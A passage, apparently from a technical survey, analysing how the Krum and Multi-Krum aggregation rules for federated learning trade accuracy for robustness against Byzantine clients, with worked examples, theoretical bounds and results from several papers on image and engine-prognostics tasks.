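Krum returns 0, although the mean is 0.4. The later version counts seven neighbours and also returns 0, because each of the six clients scores 2 and each of the four scores 4. The weight therefore stays at 0, and the next round repeats this one. A different starting weight doesn't change the outcome. At a weight of 0.7, the six clients send −0.7 and the four send 0.3, so the two groups are still one unit apart and Krum again chooses an update from the six. Averaging would settle at a weight of 0.4.

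Larger batches don't help in this example because there is no noise to remove. In a large model, they may even strengthen the bias. When noise is much larger than the distance between the camps, Krum chooses almost at random and picks from the smaller camp about four times in ten, and a random choice is right on average. As larger batches reduce the noise, Krum picks from the larger camp more consistently.

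In the example, Krum's squared error is 0.16 and the variance of the updates is 0.24, a ratio of 0.67. Bareilles and colleagues use the same arrangement to show how much worse the ratio can get when some clients are Byzantine. Suppose two of the six clients that send 0 are attackers. The honest clients are then split four against four, with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The attackers break the tie just by copying the honest clients that send 0, so Krum still returns 0. Its squared error is therefore also 0.25, and its robustness coefficient κ is at least 1.

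For any even n, the construction has n/2 − 1 clients sending 1 and n/2 + 1 sending 0, with all f attackers among the latter. If p is the share of honest clients that send 1, the squared error is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). The ratio is p/(1 − p), which works out to

κ ≥ (n − 2)/(n − 2f + 2)

For odd n the bound is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). With 100 clients, it compares as follows with the limits given earlier:

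| Assumed f | Lower bound for any rule | Lower bound for Krum | Upper bound for Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.125 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| 45 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 32.1 |

At f = 10, Krum's worst case is nearly ten times the limit that applies to every rule.

### When every client is different

With more than two kinds of data, there may be no majority for Krum to follow. Suppose five clients have so little in common that their gradients are at right angles to one another. By Pythagoras, the squared distance between two of them is the sum of their squared lengths. If the lengths are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 and the assumed f is 1, each score counts two neighbours:

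- The gradient of length 1 scores (1 + 4) + (1 + 4) = 10.
- Each gradient of length 2 scores (4 + 1) + (4 + 4) = 13.
- Each gradient of length 3 scores (9 + 1) + (9 + 4) = 23.

Krum chooses the shortest gradient, which comes from the client whose data the model already fits best or whose data require the smallest change to the model. Applying that gradient usually makes the model fit that client even better, so the client's next gradient is shorter still and Krum is likely to choose it again. Training slows to a halt because the chosen gradient approaches zero, even though the other clients' gradients are as long as before.

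Real gradients are seldom exactly at right angles, so this is only a sketch of how Krum could keep choosing the same client. If it does, federated training becomes equivalent to that client training alone.

### Handwritten digits without attackers

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi ran an early test of Krum with non-IID data and no attackers. They used MNIST but made each digit about half as common as the one before it, so the most common digit had 500 times as many images as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit and gave each client an equal consecutive share. The clients trained a convolutional network for 4,500 rounds with batches of 32 images.

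The table shows main-task accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Rule | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

Krum was less than one point less accurate than averaging on IID data, but almost nine points less accurate on non-IID data. Its non-IID accuracy also varied far more between runs, with a standard deviation of 4.75 points. The two medians did even worse, so the problem also affects rules that don't return a single update. Centred clipping, which limits how far any one update can pull the average, lost no accuracy.

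Karimireddy and colleagues explain that accuracies below 90 per cent here correspond to learning only the two or three most common digits. They had made the test images as unbalanced as the training images. The most common digit makes up about 50 per cent of such a test set, the top two 75 per cent and the top three 87 per cent. A model that recognized only the three most common digits could therefore score 87 per cent, but it would score about 30 per cent on a balanced test set.

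How the data was divided helps explain which digits the model missed. The paper's main text lists 20 clients, and its appendix lists 24. With 24, about 12 clients would have only the most common digit, six the next and three the third. The six rarest digits would fit into the data of one or two clients, whose updates Krum treats as outliers. A model that recognised only the most common digit would have scored 50 per cent, so Krum must have chosen updates from clients with other digits in some rounds.

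The appendix lists both balanced and unbalanced data for this comparison, so the IID runs may have used balanced classes. In that case, some of Krum's extra loss could come from the imbalance. Averaging scored almost the same in both columns, so the unbalanced data contained enough information to learn the task.

### An accuracy that never moved

*Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* (Sánchez Sánchez, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer case of Krum following one client. The researchers trained a network to distinguish four models of the Raspberry Pi, a small computer, by how long each takes to run a piece of code. The 55 devices belonged to five organisations, and not every organisation had devices of every model. With FedAvg and no attack, the shared model made 17 errors in about 550,000 test examples,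 an accuracy of 0.999969.

The researchers then poisoned the training data by replacing labels with wrong ones. They did this to 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the data at one, two or three organisations, which gave 12 attack scenarios. Krum's accuracy was 0.6896 in all of them. FedAvg's accuracy stayed above 0.9 with up to 50 per cent poisoning and fell steeply at 75 per cent, in some cases almost to zero.

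Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues concluded that Krum was choosing organisation 3's model every time. The resulting model recognized only two of the four device types, apparently the Raspberry Pi 1 and 3. Those two types make up 38 of the 55 devices, or 69.1 per cent. An accuracy of 0.6896 therefore fits a model that is right about 99.8 per cent of the time on those two types and always wrong on the Raspberry Pi 2 and 4.

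Krum's accuracy stays constant as poisoning increases, while FedAvg's drops sharply. Krum's accuracy held because the researchers poisoned organisations 1, 2 and 4 but never organisation 3. A server that used only organisation 3's updates would have produced the same results. The constant accuracy is therefore not evidence that Krum can withstand three malicious organisations out of five. With five clients, its guarantee covers only one attacker.

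Krum's level of accuracy matters more than how much it changes as more data is poisoned. Krum was 31 points below what FedAvg achieved without an attack, and it remained below FedAvg with up to half of the data poisoned. With one malicious organisation, the coordinate-wise median kept an accuracy of about 0.9. The same caution applies to Krum's steady 26 to 28 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the 2025 SpectralKrum experiments. Recording which client Krum selected in each round and the accuracy for each class would show whether a stable result comes from resisting attacks or from ignoring most of the clients.

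### Aircraft engines with four or six clients

More recent figures come from *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, released in August 2026. The task is to predict how many more flight cycles an engine will last, using simulated sensor data from NASA. The main setting has four clients with 50 engines each. Two clients have engines with a single type of fault, and the other two also have engines with a second type, so all four can be honest and still send different updates.

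The table gives the typical prediction error (root-mean-square error) in cycles when no client attacks, averaged over five runs. Lower is better.

| Setting | FedAvg | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four clients | 16.59 | 16.72 | 18.65 |
| Six clients | 16.50 | 16.65 | 18.37 |
| Four clients, more varied flight conditions | 20.33 | 20.95 | 23.59 |

Krum's error was 11 to 16 per cent higher than FedAvg's in all three settings. The trimmed mean is also a robust rule, but its error was at most 3 per cent higher than FedAvg's, so robustness did not require most of Krum's extra error.

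In the main setting, clients that trained alone had an average error of 17.92 cycles, slightly better than Krum's 18.65. The study considers a federated method worth using only if it has a lower error than clients training alone. But the difference here is too small to be conclusive, because Krum's error had a standard deviation of 1.73 cycles between runs. The experiment also doesn't separate bias from the effect of using less data, because each Krum update reflects 50 engines, while each FedAvg update reflects 200.

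According to the study, four clients are too few for Krum's guarantee, which requires at least five to tolerate one attacker. With n = 4 and f = 1, each score counts a single neighbour, so it is the squared distance to the nearest other update. The two closest updates always tie for the lowest score, and the order in which the server lists the clients breaks the tie. Krum can still be computed with four clients, but any protection it gives is shown only by experiment, not by proof. Krum's loss was nearly the same with six clients and f = 1, which meets the requirement, so the loss was not specific to the four-client setting.

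Krum's results under attack again included identical figures. With four clients, its mean error was 23.81 cycles under each of three attacks, with a standard deviation of 10.01. The study found that within each run, Krum tended to choose the same honest client whichever attack was under way. That client's model had an error of about 19 cycles in four of the five runs and about 41 in the fifth, so the quality of the shared model depended more on which client Krum chose than on the attack.

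### Who bears the loss?

Krum spreads its loss unevenly across clients. In the example with two camps, averaging leaves the weight at 0.4, so its squared distance from each group's best value is 0.16 for the six clients in the majority and 0.36 for the other four. Krum leaves the weight at 0, which lowers the squared distance to 0 for the majority but raises it to 1 for the minority.

The organisations with a Raspberry Pi 2 or 4 received a shared model that never recognized those devices, even though models trained on their own data would have recognized them. Organisation 3 also gained little, since the shared model was roughly the one it could have trained by itself.

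A hospital with unusual patients faces the same risk, and main-task accuracy may not reveal it. If such patients make up 5 per cent of the test set, a model that fails on all of them loses at most five percentage points of accuracy. The server can detect this by measuring accuracy separately for each client or class, if the test data contain enough rare cases.

### Unusual clients and attackers can look alike

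No aggregation rule can fully solve this problem if the server has access only to the updates. Karimireddy and colleagues describe a server that receives one update very different from the rest. The server should ignore that update if it comes from an attacker, but it may be the most valuable update of the round if it comes from an honest client with rare data.

In the earlier example with 90 clients sending 0 and ten sending 1, the right answer is 0 if the ten are attackers and 0.1 if they are honest. The server receives the same updates in both cases and must give the same answer, so it is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. The ten clients can send the same updates in every later round too, so more training does not help. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that such a limit holds for any training algorithm, and the limit of order (f/n) · G² given earlier comes from their result.

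This limit shrinks as the share of attackers falls, but Allouah and colleagues showed that Krum's coefficient does not. Part of Krum's loss is therefore avoidable, and the rest comes from having to tolerate attackers who may resemble honest clients.

Attackers can also exploit the fact that Krum selects an update close to others. In the "mimic" attack, which Karimireddy and colleagues introduced, every Byzantine client copies the updates of one honest client. Each copy is a valid update, but together they make that client's data look more typical than they are. With five attackers among 25 clients and each digit equally common, Krum's accuracy on MNIST was 90 per cent on IID data and 37 per cent on non-IID data. Averaging achieved about 93 per cent in both cases.

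Krum can even choose attackers over honest clients. In another experiment, two of 20 clients trained on wrong labels, and Krum chose one of them almost every time. This is probably because each honest client had data for only one or two digits, while the attackers could draw on the whole dataset. The attackers' updates would then lie close to each other and nearer the middle of the group.

The limit does not apply in the same form if one model can fit every client's data, because the honest gradients then all shrink to zero at the same weights. Karimireddy and colleagues model this by assuming that the variance of the honest gradients is at most B²‖g‖², where g is their mean and B measures how much the clients differ. They prove that, under this assumption, suitable rules can reach an optimum if B is small enough.

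Plain Krum would need the clients to be quite similar. Its error is at most √κ · B · ‖g‖, which is guaranteed to be less than ‖g‖ only if B < 1/√κ. For 100 clients with f = 10, the upper bound on κ gives a threshold of 0.39. By comparison, B is 3 for ten equally common kinds of client whose gradients are equal in length and at right angles to each other.

A server can handle differences between clients better if it has information beyond their updates. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi cite methods that overcome these differences when the server holds the entire training dataset, which is possible in a data centre but not in federated learning.

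## How much accuracy does Multi-Krum recover?

Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping only one. This recovers most of the accuracy that Krum loses to sampling noise, and some of what it loses when clients hold different data. The gain depends on m, the number of updates averaged, but a larger m also makes it easier for a Byzantine update to be included in the average.

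### Averaging the lowest scores

The server computes the Krum scores as before, takes the m updates with the lowest scores and returns their mean. With m = 1, this is Krum. With m = n − f, the number of updates averaged equals the minimum number of honest clients. With m = n, the server averages every update, so the scores no longer matter and one Byzantine client can again dictate the result. Averaging the selected updates adds little to Krum's running time.

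In the earlier example with five honest clients and two that send −4, the five lowest scores all belong to honest clients. With m = 5, Multi-Krum therefore returns the mean of their updates, 1.0, while Krum returns 1.2.

Multi-Krum does less well with the seven honest clients that send 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.4. The two lowest values have the highest scores, so with m = 5 the server drops them and averages the rest. The result is 1.18, only slightly closer to the honest mean of 1.0 than Krum's 1.2, because both dropped updates are below that mean.

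Such an unlucky selection matters less in a large model with IID data, because the updates have almost equal scores and the selection is close to random. The mean of the m selected updates then has about 1/m of one client's noise variance. With 100 honest clients and m = 90, Multi-Krum has 1.1 per cent of that variance, compared with 1 per cent for averaging. In the earlier training example with a learning rate of 0.1, the long-run squared distance from the minimum would fall from 0.053 under Krum to 0.0006 under Multi-Krum. Averaging would give 0.0005.

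Differences between clients' data are harder to average away. In the earlier example of ten clients, six send 0 and four send 1, with an assumed f of 2. Each 0 has a lower score than each 1, so with m = 8 the server averages all six 0s and two of the 1s and gets 0.25, while the honest mean is 0.4. If training continues, the weight settles at 0.25, and its squared distance from the minority's best value is 0.56, compared with 0.36 under averaging and 1 under Krum.

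With m = 6, Multi-Krum returns 0, just as Krum does, because all six selected updates come from the majority. Noise starts to fall once m reaches 2, but the bias against unusual clients shrinks only when m is large enough to include their updates.

### The first version removed each winner

Blanchard and colleagues originally described a different procedure, called m-Krum. The server runs Krum, removes the winner and runs Krum again on the remaining updates, until it has m winners to average. Each removal changes the scores of the remaining updates, so m-Krum and Multi-Krum can select different ones. m-Krum also takes about m times as long, because it reruns the whole calculation for each winner.

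The 2017 preprint requires n − m > 2f + 2 for this procedure. Each run usually removes an honest update, so the attackers' share of the list grows. In the example with two clients at −4, the first two runs select 1.2 and 0.9. Five updates then remain, and Krum counts only one neighbour for each. The two Byzantine updates are identical, so each scores zero and the third run selects −4. Multi-Krum avoids this problem because it computes every score from the full list.

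### From a proof sketch to a proof

The preprint gives a short proof sketch for m-Krum, which applies the Krum theorem to each run in turn. If every winner points roughly along the true gradient, so does their average. The sketch has a gap because the theorem assumes independent honest updates, and the honest updates that remain after a run are no longer a random sample. Blanchard and colleagues also suggested selecting the m updates with the lowest scores at once, which is now the usual Multi-Krum, but they left its resilience as an open problem.

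*AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2019) took up that problem for a software framework built on TensorFlow. The accompanying report, *Supplementary proofs*, argues that Multi-Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient for any m up to n − f − 2. Its argument is that if each selected update lies, on average, within a cone around the true gradient, their mean does too, because a cone of less than 90 degrees is convex. It should therefore be enough to check the selected update with the highest score.

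The proof assumes that this update scores no higher than any honest update. That is true of Krum's winner, which has the lowest score of all, but not necessarily of the last update that Multi-Krum selects. However, if a Byzantine update is among the m selected and m is at most n − f, at least one honest update is left out, and it scores at least as high as the Byzantine one. Distances between honest updates therefore still limit how far away the Byzantine update can be, although the proof's constant may have to change.

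The constant η also differs between the lemma and its derivation. For 20 clients with f = 6 and m = 12, the printed formula gives 10.9, while the derivation gives 14.4, the same value as for Krum. Even if the argument is sound, it does not show that averaging more updates relaxes the requirement on noise.

In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the error of a close variant, which counts one more neighbour in each score, is at most a fixed multiple λ of the largest distance between any two honest updates. For the version that selects a single update, λ is 2.06 when n = 100 and f = 10.

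Bareilles and colleagues describe their 2026 result as the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. The claim makes most sense in terms of their own measure, the robustness coefficient κ, which compares the squared error with the variance of the honest updates. The 2022 criterion already implies a finite κ, since the squared distance between two honest updates is at most 2(n − f) times their variance. But a bound derived this way grows with the number of clients, whereas the 2026 bound depends only on the ratios between n, f and m.

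### How the worst case changes with m

The new proof uses the later version of the score, with the extra neighbour. It first shows that Krum's upper bound on κ holds for every m up to n − f. The average score of the selected updates is at most twice the honest variance, the same limit that applies to the score of Krum's winner. The squared distance from the selected updates' mean to the honest mean is at most the average of their individual squared distances to the honest mean.

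For larger m, Bareilles and colleagues obtain a better bound by separating the selected updates into honest and Byzantine ones. At most f of the m are Byzantine, so together they have a weight of at most f/m in the average. For m between f and n − f, this leads to

κ ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · ( √((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m )²

The theorem uses whichever of the two bounds is lower. Its printed statement has the inequality reversed, but the proof establishes an upper bound.

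With 100 clients and f = 10, the worst-case bound improves much later than the typical noise does:

| m | Noise variance relative to one client's | Upper bound on κ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 6.56 |
| 10 | about 10% | 6.56 |
| 50 | about 2% | 4.95 |
| 90 | about 1.1% | 2.62 |

The noise column assumes a large model, IID data and no attack. Averaging ten updates removes most of the noise, but the bound on κ doesn't start to fall until m = 39. When attackers are a negligible share of the clients, the bound starts to fall when m is about 17 per cent of n.

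Bareilles and colleagues also show how badly Multi-Krum can do with m = n − f. Applied to 100 clients, their construction has 80 honest clients send 0, ten honest clients send −1 and ten attackers send 0.99. The attackers are slightly closer to the 80 than the ten honest clients at −1 are, so they have lower scores. Multi-Krum averages the 80 zeros with the ten attackers' updates and returns 0.11, although the honest mean is −0.11. As the attackers' value approaches 1, the ratio of squared error to variance approaches 0.5. In general, κ is at least 4f/(n − 2f) when n is greater than 3f.

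For n = 100, f = 10 and m = 90, Multi-Krum's coefficient κ therefore lies between 0.5 and 2.62, and Krum's lies between 1.20 and 6.56. The ranges overlap, so the bounds alone do not prove that Multi-Krum has the better worst case. However, they do give Multi-Krum a better guarantee for training on non-IID data. The honest clients' average gradient may remain up to 3.2 times as long as G, which measures how much their gradients differ, compared with 5.1 times under Krum.

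Multi-Krum's advantage over Krum shrinks as the attackers' share grows. With f = 30 and m = 70, the upper bounds are 7.8 for Multi-Krum and 10.2 for Krum, and with f = 45 both are 32.1. The new bound is loose when there are few attackers. With f = 0 and m = n, the formula gives 1, even though Multi-Krum is then plain averaging, whose coefficient is zero. For 100 clients with f = 10, the trimmed mean's proven bound of 0.84 is still well below Multi-Krum's 2.62.

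### How much slower is it than averaging?

Two analyses from 2019 give different figures for how much Multi-Krum slows training when no client attacks. Both set m to n − f − 2. *Supplementary proofs* puts Multi-Krum's speed at √(m/n) times that of averaging, while El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, put it at m/n times. With 100 clients and f = 10, m is 88, so Multi-Krum's speed is 0.94 times that of averaging by the first analysis and 0.88 times by the second.

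The difference comes from the assumed effect of averaging m gradients. One analysis assumes that the error of SGD shrinks in proportion to 1/√m and the other assumes 1/m, but neither derives its rate. Both rates have a plausible interpretation, since averaging reduces the variance of the noise by a factor of m and its typical size by a factor of √m. In a standard analysis of SGD, the noise term after T rounds is proportional to 1/√(mT). Multi-Krum's noise term is therefore √(n/m) times larger than that of averaging all n gradients for the same number of rounds, and it needs n/m times as many rounds to reach the same value.

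El-Mhamdi and colleagues define the slowdown in steps, so m/n fits their definition. With m = 88, Multi-Krum would need about 14 per cent more rounds than averaging, whereas Krum could need 100 times as many. These ratios apply only once noise limits progress, which it usually doesn't do early in training.

Multi-Krum's disadvantage is greater in small federations. With ten clients and f = 3, it averages only m = n − f − 2 = 5 updates, so training may take twice as many rounds as it would if the server averaged all ten. If the server assumes one attacker instead of three, m rises to 7. Assuming fewer attackers can therefore improve accuracy with Multi-Krum, although it hardly changes Krum's noise.

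Computing the distances also takes time. Damaskinos and colleagues measured a 19 per cent overhead for Multi-Krum compared with standard TensorFlow when there was no attack.

### Measurements without attackers

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested Multi-Krum on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, with 11 honest clients and f set to 2. The clients trained a convolutional network with 431,080 weights for 3,000 rounds, and the researchers recorded the best test accuracy in each run for batch sizes from 5 to 50. Multi-Krum, which averaged seven updates, came close to the accuracy of averaging all 11, while the coordinate-wise median was noticeably less accurate. They did not test Krum, so the experiment does not measure how much of Krum's lost accuracy Multi-Krum recovers.

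*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) compares Multi-Krum directly with Krum. It calls one of its baselines Bulyan, but defines it as the mean of the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, which is Multi-Krum with m = 5. The table shows main-task accuracy in per cent over the last ten rounds, without attackers.

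| Dataset | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 84.4 | 82.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 85.2 | 88.2 |
| Handwritten digits (EMNIST), IID | 98.4 | 98.9 |
| EMNIST, one writer per client | 89.9 | 93.0 |
| Smiling faces (CelebA), IID | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| CelebA, one celebrity per client | 72.4 | 81.0 |

The two largest gains, 8.6 and 3.1 points, came when each client held one person's photographs or handwriting. Unlike the six identical updates in the two-camp example, updates from five such clients can differ, so averaging them can offset some of each client's peculiarities. On CIFAR-10 and the IID version of CelebA, Multi-Krum was slightly less accurate than Krum. The tables don't report the spread between runs, so these small losses may be chance, but averaging five updates does not guarantee an improvement. García-Márquez and colleagues did not include plain averaging in these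 tables, so the share of Krum's accuracy loss that Multi-Krum recovered is unknown.

### Measurements under attack

*FedGreed* (Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) compared all three rules on the same tasks. Ten clients trained image classifiers for 50 rounds, and attacks began in round 10. The data were non-IID, with mild or strong differences between clients. Without attackers, Krum was much less accurate than averaging. It reached 44.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 with mild differences, compared with 65.3 for averaging, and 33.1 per cent on MNIST with strong differences, compared with 97.4.

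Without attackers, Multi-Krum's results nearly matched those of averaging, but this is weak evidence that it recovers accuracy. The researchers set m to the number of honest clients, which would be all ten when there are no attackers. Multi-Krum would then average every update.

The runs with three attackers are more informative, because Multi-Krum then averaged seven updates. In one attack, the malicious clients added random noise to their updates, and in the other they trained on wrong labels. The table shows mean accuracy in per cent from round 10 onwards, averaged over three runs.

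| Data | Averaging, no attack | Krum, noise | Multi-Krum, noise | Averaging, noise | Krum, wrong labels | Multi-Krum, wrong labels | Averaging, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, mild | 65.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 11.0 | 34.4 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 49.5 | 16.0 | 23.8 | 10.1 | 16.4 | 23.2 | 34.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, mild | 88.8 | 75.8 | 87.6 | 28.9 | 75.3 | 73.3 | 81.5 |
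| Fashion-MNIST, strong | 82.3 | 31.4 | 79.8 | 17.2 | 23.5 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| MNIST, mild | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.2 | 10.4 | 92.3 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| MNIST, strong | 97.4 | 33.6 | 92.3 | 18.0 | 30.1 | 59.4 | 83.8 |

Against random noise, Multi-Krum closed 85 to 99 per cent of the accuracy gap between Krum and attack-free averaging when differences between clients were mild. When the differences were strong, it still closed more than 90 per cent of the gap on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only 23 per cent on CIFAR-10.

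When attackers trained on wrong labels, Multi-Krum usually beat Krum, but plain averaging beat Multi-Krum in five of the six settings. Such an attacker sends an update of ordinary size, which does limited damage when averaged with nine others. Multi-Krum may let some of these updates in while excluding honest clients with unusual data, so filtering can lose more accuracy than it saves.

When five of the ten clients were malicious, Multi-Krum sometimes failed where Krum did not. On CIFAR-10 with mild differences and random noise, Krum reached 46.7 per cent accuracy and Multi-Krum 11.0, about the level of guessing. On MNIST with wrong labels and mild differences, Krum reached 94.4 per cent and Multi-Krum 39.0. These cases lie outside the guarantees of both rules, which require a majority of honest clients, but they show how the rules differ. To keep attackers out entirely, Krum needs only the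 lowest-scoring update to be honest, whereas Multi-Krum with m = 5 needs all five of its chosen updates to be honest.

Bareilles and colleagues cite the *FedGreed* results among several comparisons that they say all show that Multi-Krum improves on Krum in both robustness and speed. Most of the results with three attackers support this, but these failures do not. Multi-Krum's advantage is clearest when honest clients are a secure majority, as in the SpectralKrum experiments described earlier, which had two attackers among ten clients.

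### How large should m be?

If the true number of Byzantine clients exceeds n − m, there are fewer than m honest updates, so the average must include at least one Byzantine update, however the updates are scored. The attacker can then send a vector as large as it likes. For example, with seven clients, two of which send −4, setting m = 6 includes one of those two in the average and lowers the result to 0.17. If they send −400 instead, the result is about −66.

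A Byzantine update can also enter the average earlier, by scoring lower than an honest update at the edge of the group. Suppose both attackers send 1.9 and the honest clients send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4. Each attacker scores 0.74, while the honest 0.5 scores 0.90. With m = 5, Multi-Krum drops 0.5 and includes one 1.9, so its average is 1.28. Krum still returns 1.2.

The table shows how the choice of m affects the seven-client examples, which all have an honest mean of 1.0 and use an assumed f of 2.

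| m | Two clients send −4 | Two clients send 1.9 | All seven honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 7 | −0.43 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

No value of m is best in all three cases. Setting m = n − f − 2, which is 3 here, excludes both pairs of attackers but leaves most of the error when every client is honest. Only m = 7 removes that error, but it offers no protection against attackers.

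Averaging can also limit the damage when attackers' updates are selected. If the two Byzantine clients both send 0.5, matching the lowest honest update, Krum returns 0.5. With m = 5, Multi-Krum selects all three copies of 0.5 plus 1.0 and 1.2, and returns 0.74. Two of the five selected updates come from attackers, but the honest ones bring the result closer to the mean.

In a large federation, choosing a lower m for safety adds little noise. With 100 clients and f = 10, lowering m from 90 to 88 raises the noise variance by about 2 per cent, and even m = 50 gives only twice the noise variance of averaging all 100. An operator who is unsure how many clients are attackers can therefore choose m well below n − f if the clients' data are similar. If the data differ strongly, a smaller m is more likely to leave out honest clients with unusual data.

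## What else lowers the cost?

Multi-Krum averages updates after scoring them. Other changes keep Krum's distance test but alter its inputs or what it compares. Mixing the updates before the test reduces both sampling noise and the bias against clients with unusual data. Momentum reduces only the noise, and comparing the directions of updates mainly helps when clients hold different data. Estimating f, the number of attackers Krum allows for, means the server doesn't have to guess it. Selecting clients as a group and adding Bulyan's second filter mainly improve protection.

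### Mixing updates before choosing

Allouah and colleagues introduced nearest-neighbour mixing, which adds two steps before Krum:

1. For each update, the server finds the n − f nearest updates, counting the update itself.
2. It replaces the update with the mean of that group.

Krum then chooses among the n mixed updates. In the example with five honest clients and two at −4, the five updates nearest to each honest update are the five honest ones. All five therefore become 1.0, the honest mean, while each −4 becomes −1.12. Krum returns 1.0 with mixing and 1.2 without it. If the attackers send 0.5 instead, Krum returns 0.68 with mixing and 0.5 without it.

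Mixing also reduces bias. In the example with two camps, six clients send 0, four send 1 and the assumed f is 2. Mixing changes each 0 to 0.25 and each 1 to 0.5, so Krum returns 0.25 instead of 0, which is closer to the honest mean of 0.4. Multi-Krum with m = 8 also returns 0.25, without mixing.

When nobody attacks, a short calculation limits the error for any data. Krum now returns the mean of some n − f honest updates. Suppose this mean lies a distance a from the mean of all n. The f updates left out must balance it, so their mean lies (n − f)/f times as far away on the other side. If v is the variance of all the updates, then

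n · v ≥ (n − f) · a² + f · ((n − f)/f)² · a² = n(n − f)/f · a²

so a² is at most f/(n − f) · v. This equals the lower bound that Yang, Shi and Li proved for any rule built to tolerate f attackers. With 100 clients and an assumed f of 10, the coefficient is at most 0.11, whereas plain Krum's is at least 0.96. Multi-Krum with m = n − f has the same limit, because it too returns the mean of n − f updates. With an assumed f of zero, mixing turns every update into the overall mean, and the server is back to plain averaging.

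The guarantee is weaker when clients do attack. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's robustness coefficient from κ to at most

8f(κ + 1)/(n − f)

The idea is that two groups of n − f updates share at least n − 2f members, so mixed updates lie close together when f is small. For 100 clients, using their bound of 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) for Krum, the results are:

| Byzantine clients (f) | Bound for Krum | Bound with mixing |
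|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.06 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 6.33 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 6.75 | 6.89 |

With one attacker, the guarantee on the honest clients' average gradient improves from 4.9 to 1.5 times G, which measures how much their gradients differ, but with ten attackers the guarantee does not improve. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* extends the bound to servers that assume too many attackers. When the server assumes f = 10 but there are no attackers, the extended bound is 9.3, far above the 0.11 derived above, so these formulas can greatly overstate the error.

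Experiments also suggest that mixing helps more than the bounds imply. Allouah and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them Byzantine, and very uneven data. Mixing worsened the formula's bound from 8.7 to 23.8 but raised accuracy under every attack. The table shows the highest main-task accuracy (%) during 800 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Krum | Bucketing, then Krum | Mixing, then Krum |
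|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift within the honest spread | 10.2 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| *Fall of Empires* | 10.3 | 36.1 | 70.1 |
| Wrong labels | 12.8 | 56.2 | 93.1 |
| Sign flip | 51.2 | 47.5 | 82.4 |
| Mimic | 86.8 | 94.9 | 97.7 |

Averaging without attackers reached 98.0 per cent. Recording each run's best round overstates the accuracy of methods that fluctuate between rounds, because a server would need test data to know when to stop. The comparison also includes attackers throughout, so it does not measure how much accuracy mixing recovers when every client is honest.

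Mixing also helped other rules. It raised the trimmed mean's lowest accuracy across the five attacks from 27.5 to 79.0 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent for Krum. There is therefore less reason to prefer Krum when the server mixes the updates.

Mixing requires extra computation. Finding the neighbours takes O(dn²) time, the same order as Krum itself, and the server must then form n new vectors and compare them. The result is also no longer a single client's update, so an attacker whose update is close to the honest ones can contribute to it even when Krum chooses an honest client's mixed update.

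### Random buckets

In bucketing, which Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed, the server divides the updates at random into small groups called buckets, averages each bucket and runs Krum on the averages. With IID data, buckets of two halve the noise variance and buckets of four cut it to a quarter.

However, one Byzantine update contaminates its whole bucket. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine. Buckets of two leave Krum with 50 inputs, up to 10 of them contaminated, so the attackers' share can double to 20 per cent. It can reach 40 per cent with buckets of four and 50 per cent with buckets of five, and no rule can tolerate 50 per cent. Bucketing therefore cannot get Krum's noise much below a quarter of one client's in this case. Nearest-neighbour mixing reduces it to about a ninetieth, because each mixed update averages 90 others.

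Random groups give unusual clients a better chance than nearest-neighbour mixing does. If the ten clients in the two-camp example form random pairs, a pair's average can be 0, 0.5 or 1. Using the later version of Krum with an assumed f of 2, and breaking ties at random, the server gets 0 in some rounds and 0.5 in others. The long-run average is 0.33, closer to the honest mean of 0.4 than the 0.25 that nearest-neighbour mixing gives every time. However, the result varies more between rounds, and an unlucky shuffle can spread the attackers across as many groups as possible. Allouah and colleagues point out that this randomness remains even when every client computes an exact gradient.

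### Momentum at the client

A client can reduce its own noise by sending momentum, the running average of its gradients. In round t it computes

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ

where gₜ is its new gradient, mₜ₋₁ is what it sent last time, and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = 0.9, the new gradient has a weight of 10 per cent, the previous one 9 per cent, the one before that 8.1 per cent, and so on. If the noise is independent between rounds, the variance of what the client sends settles at (1 − β)/(1 + β), or about 5 per cent, of a single gradient's.

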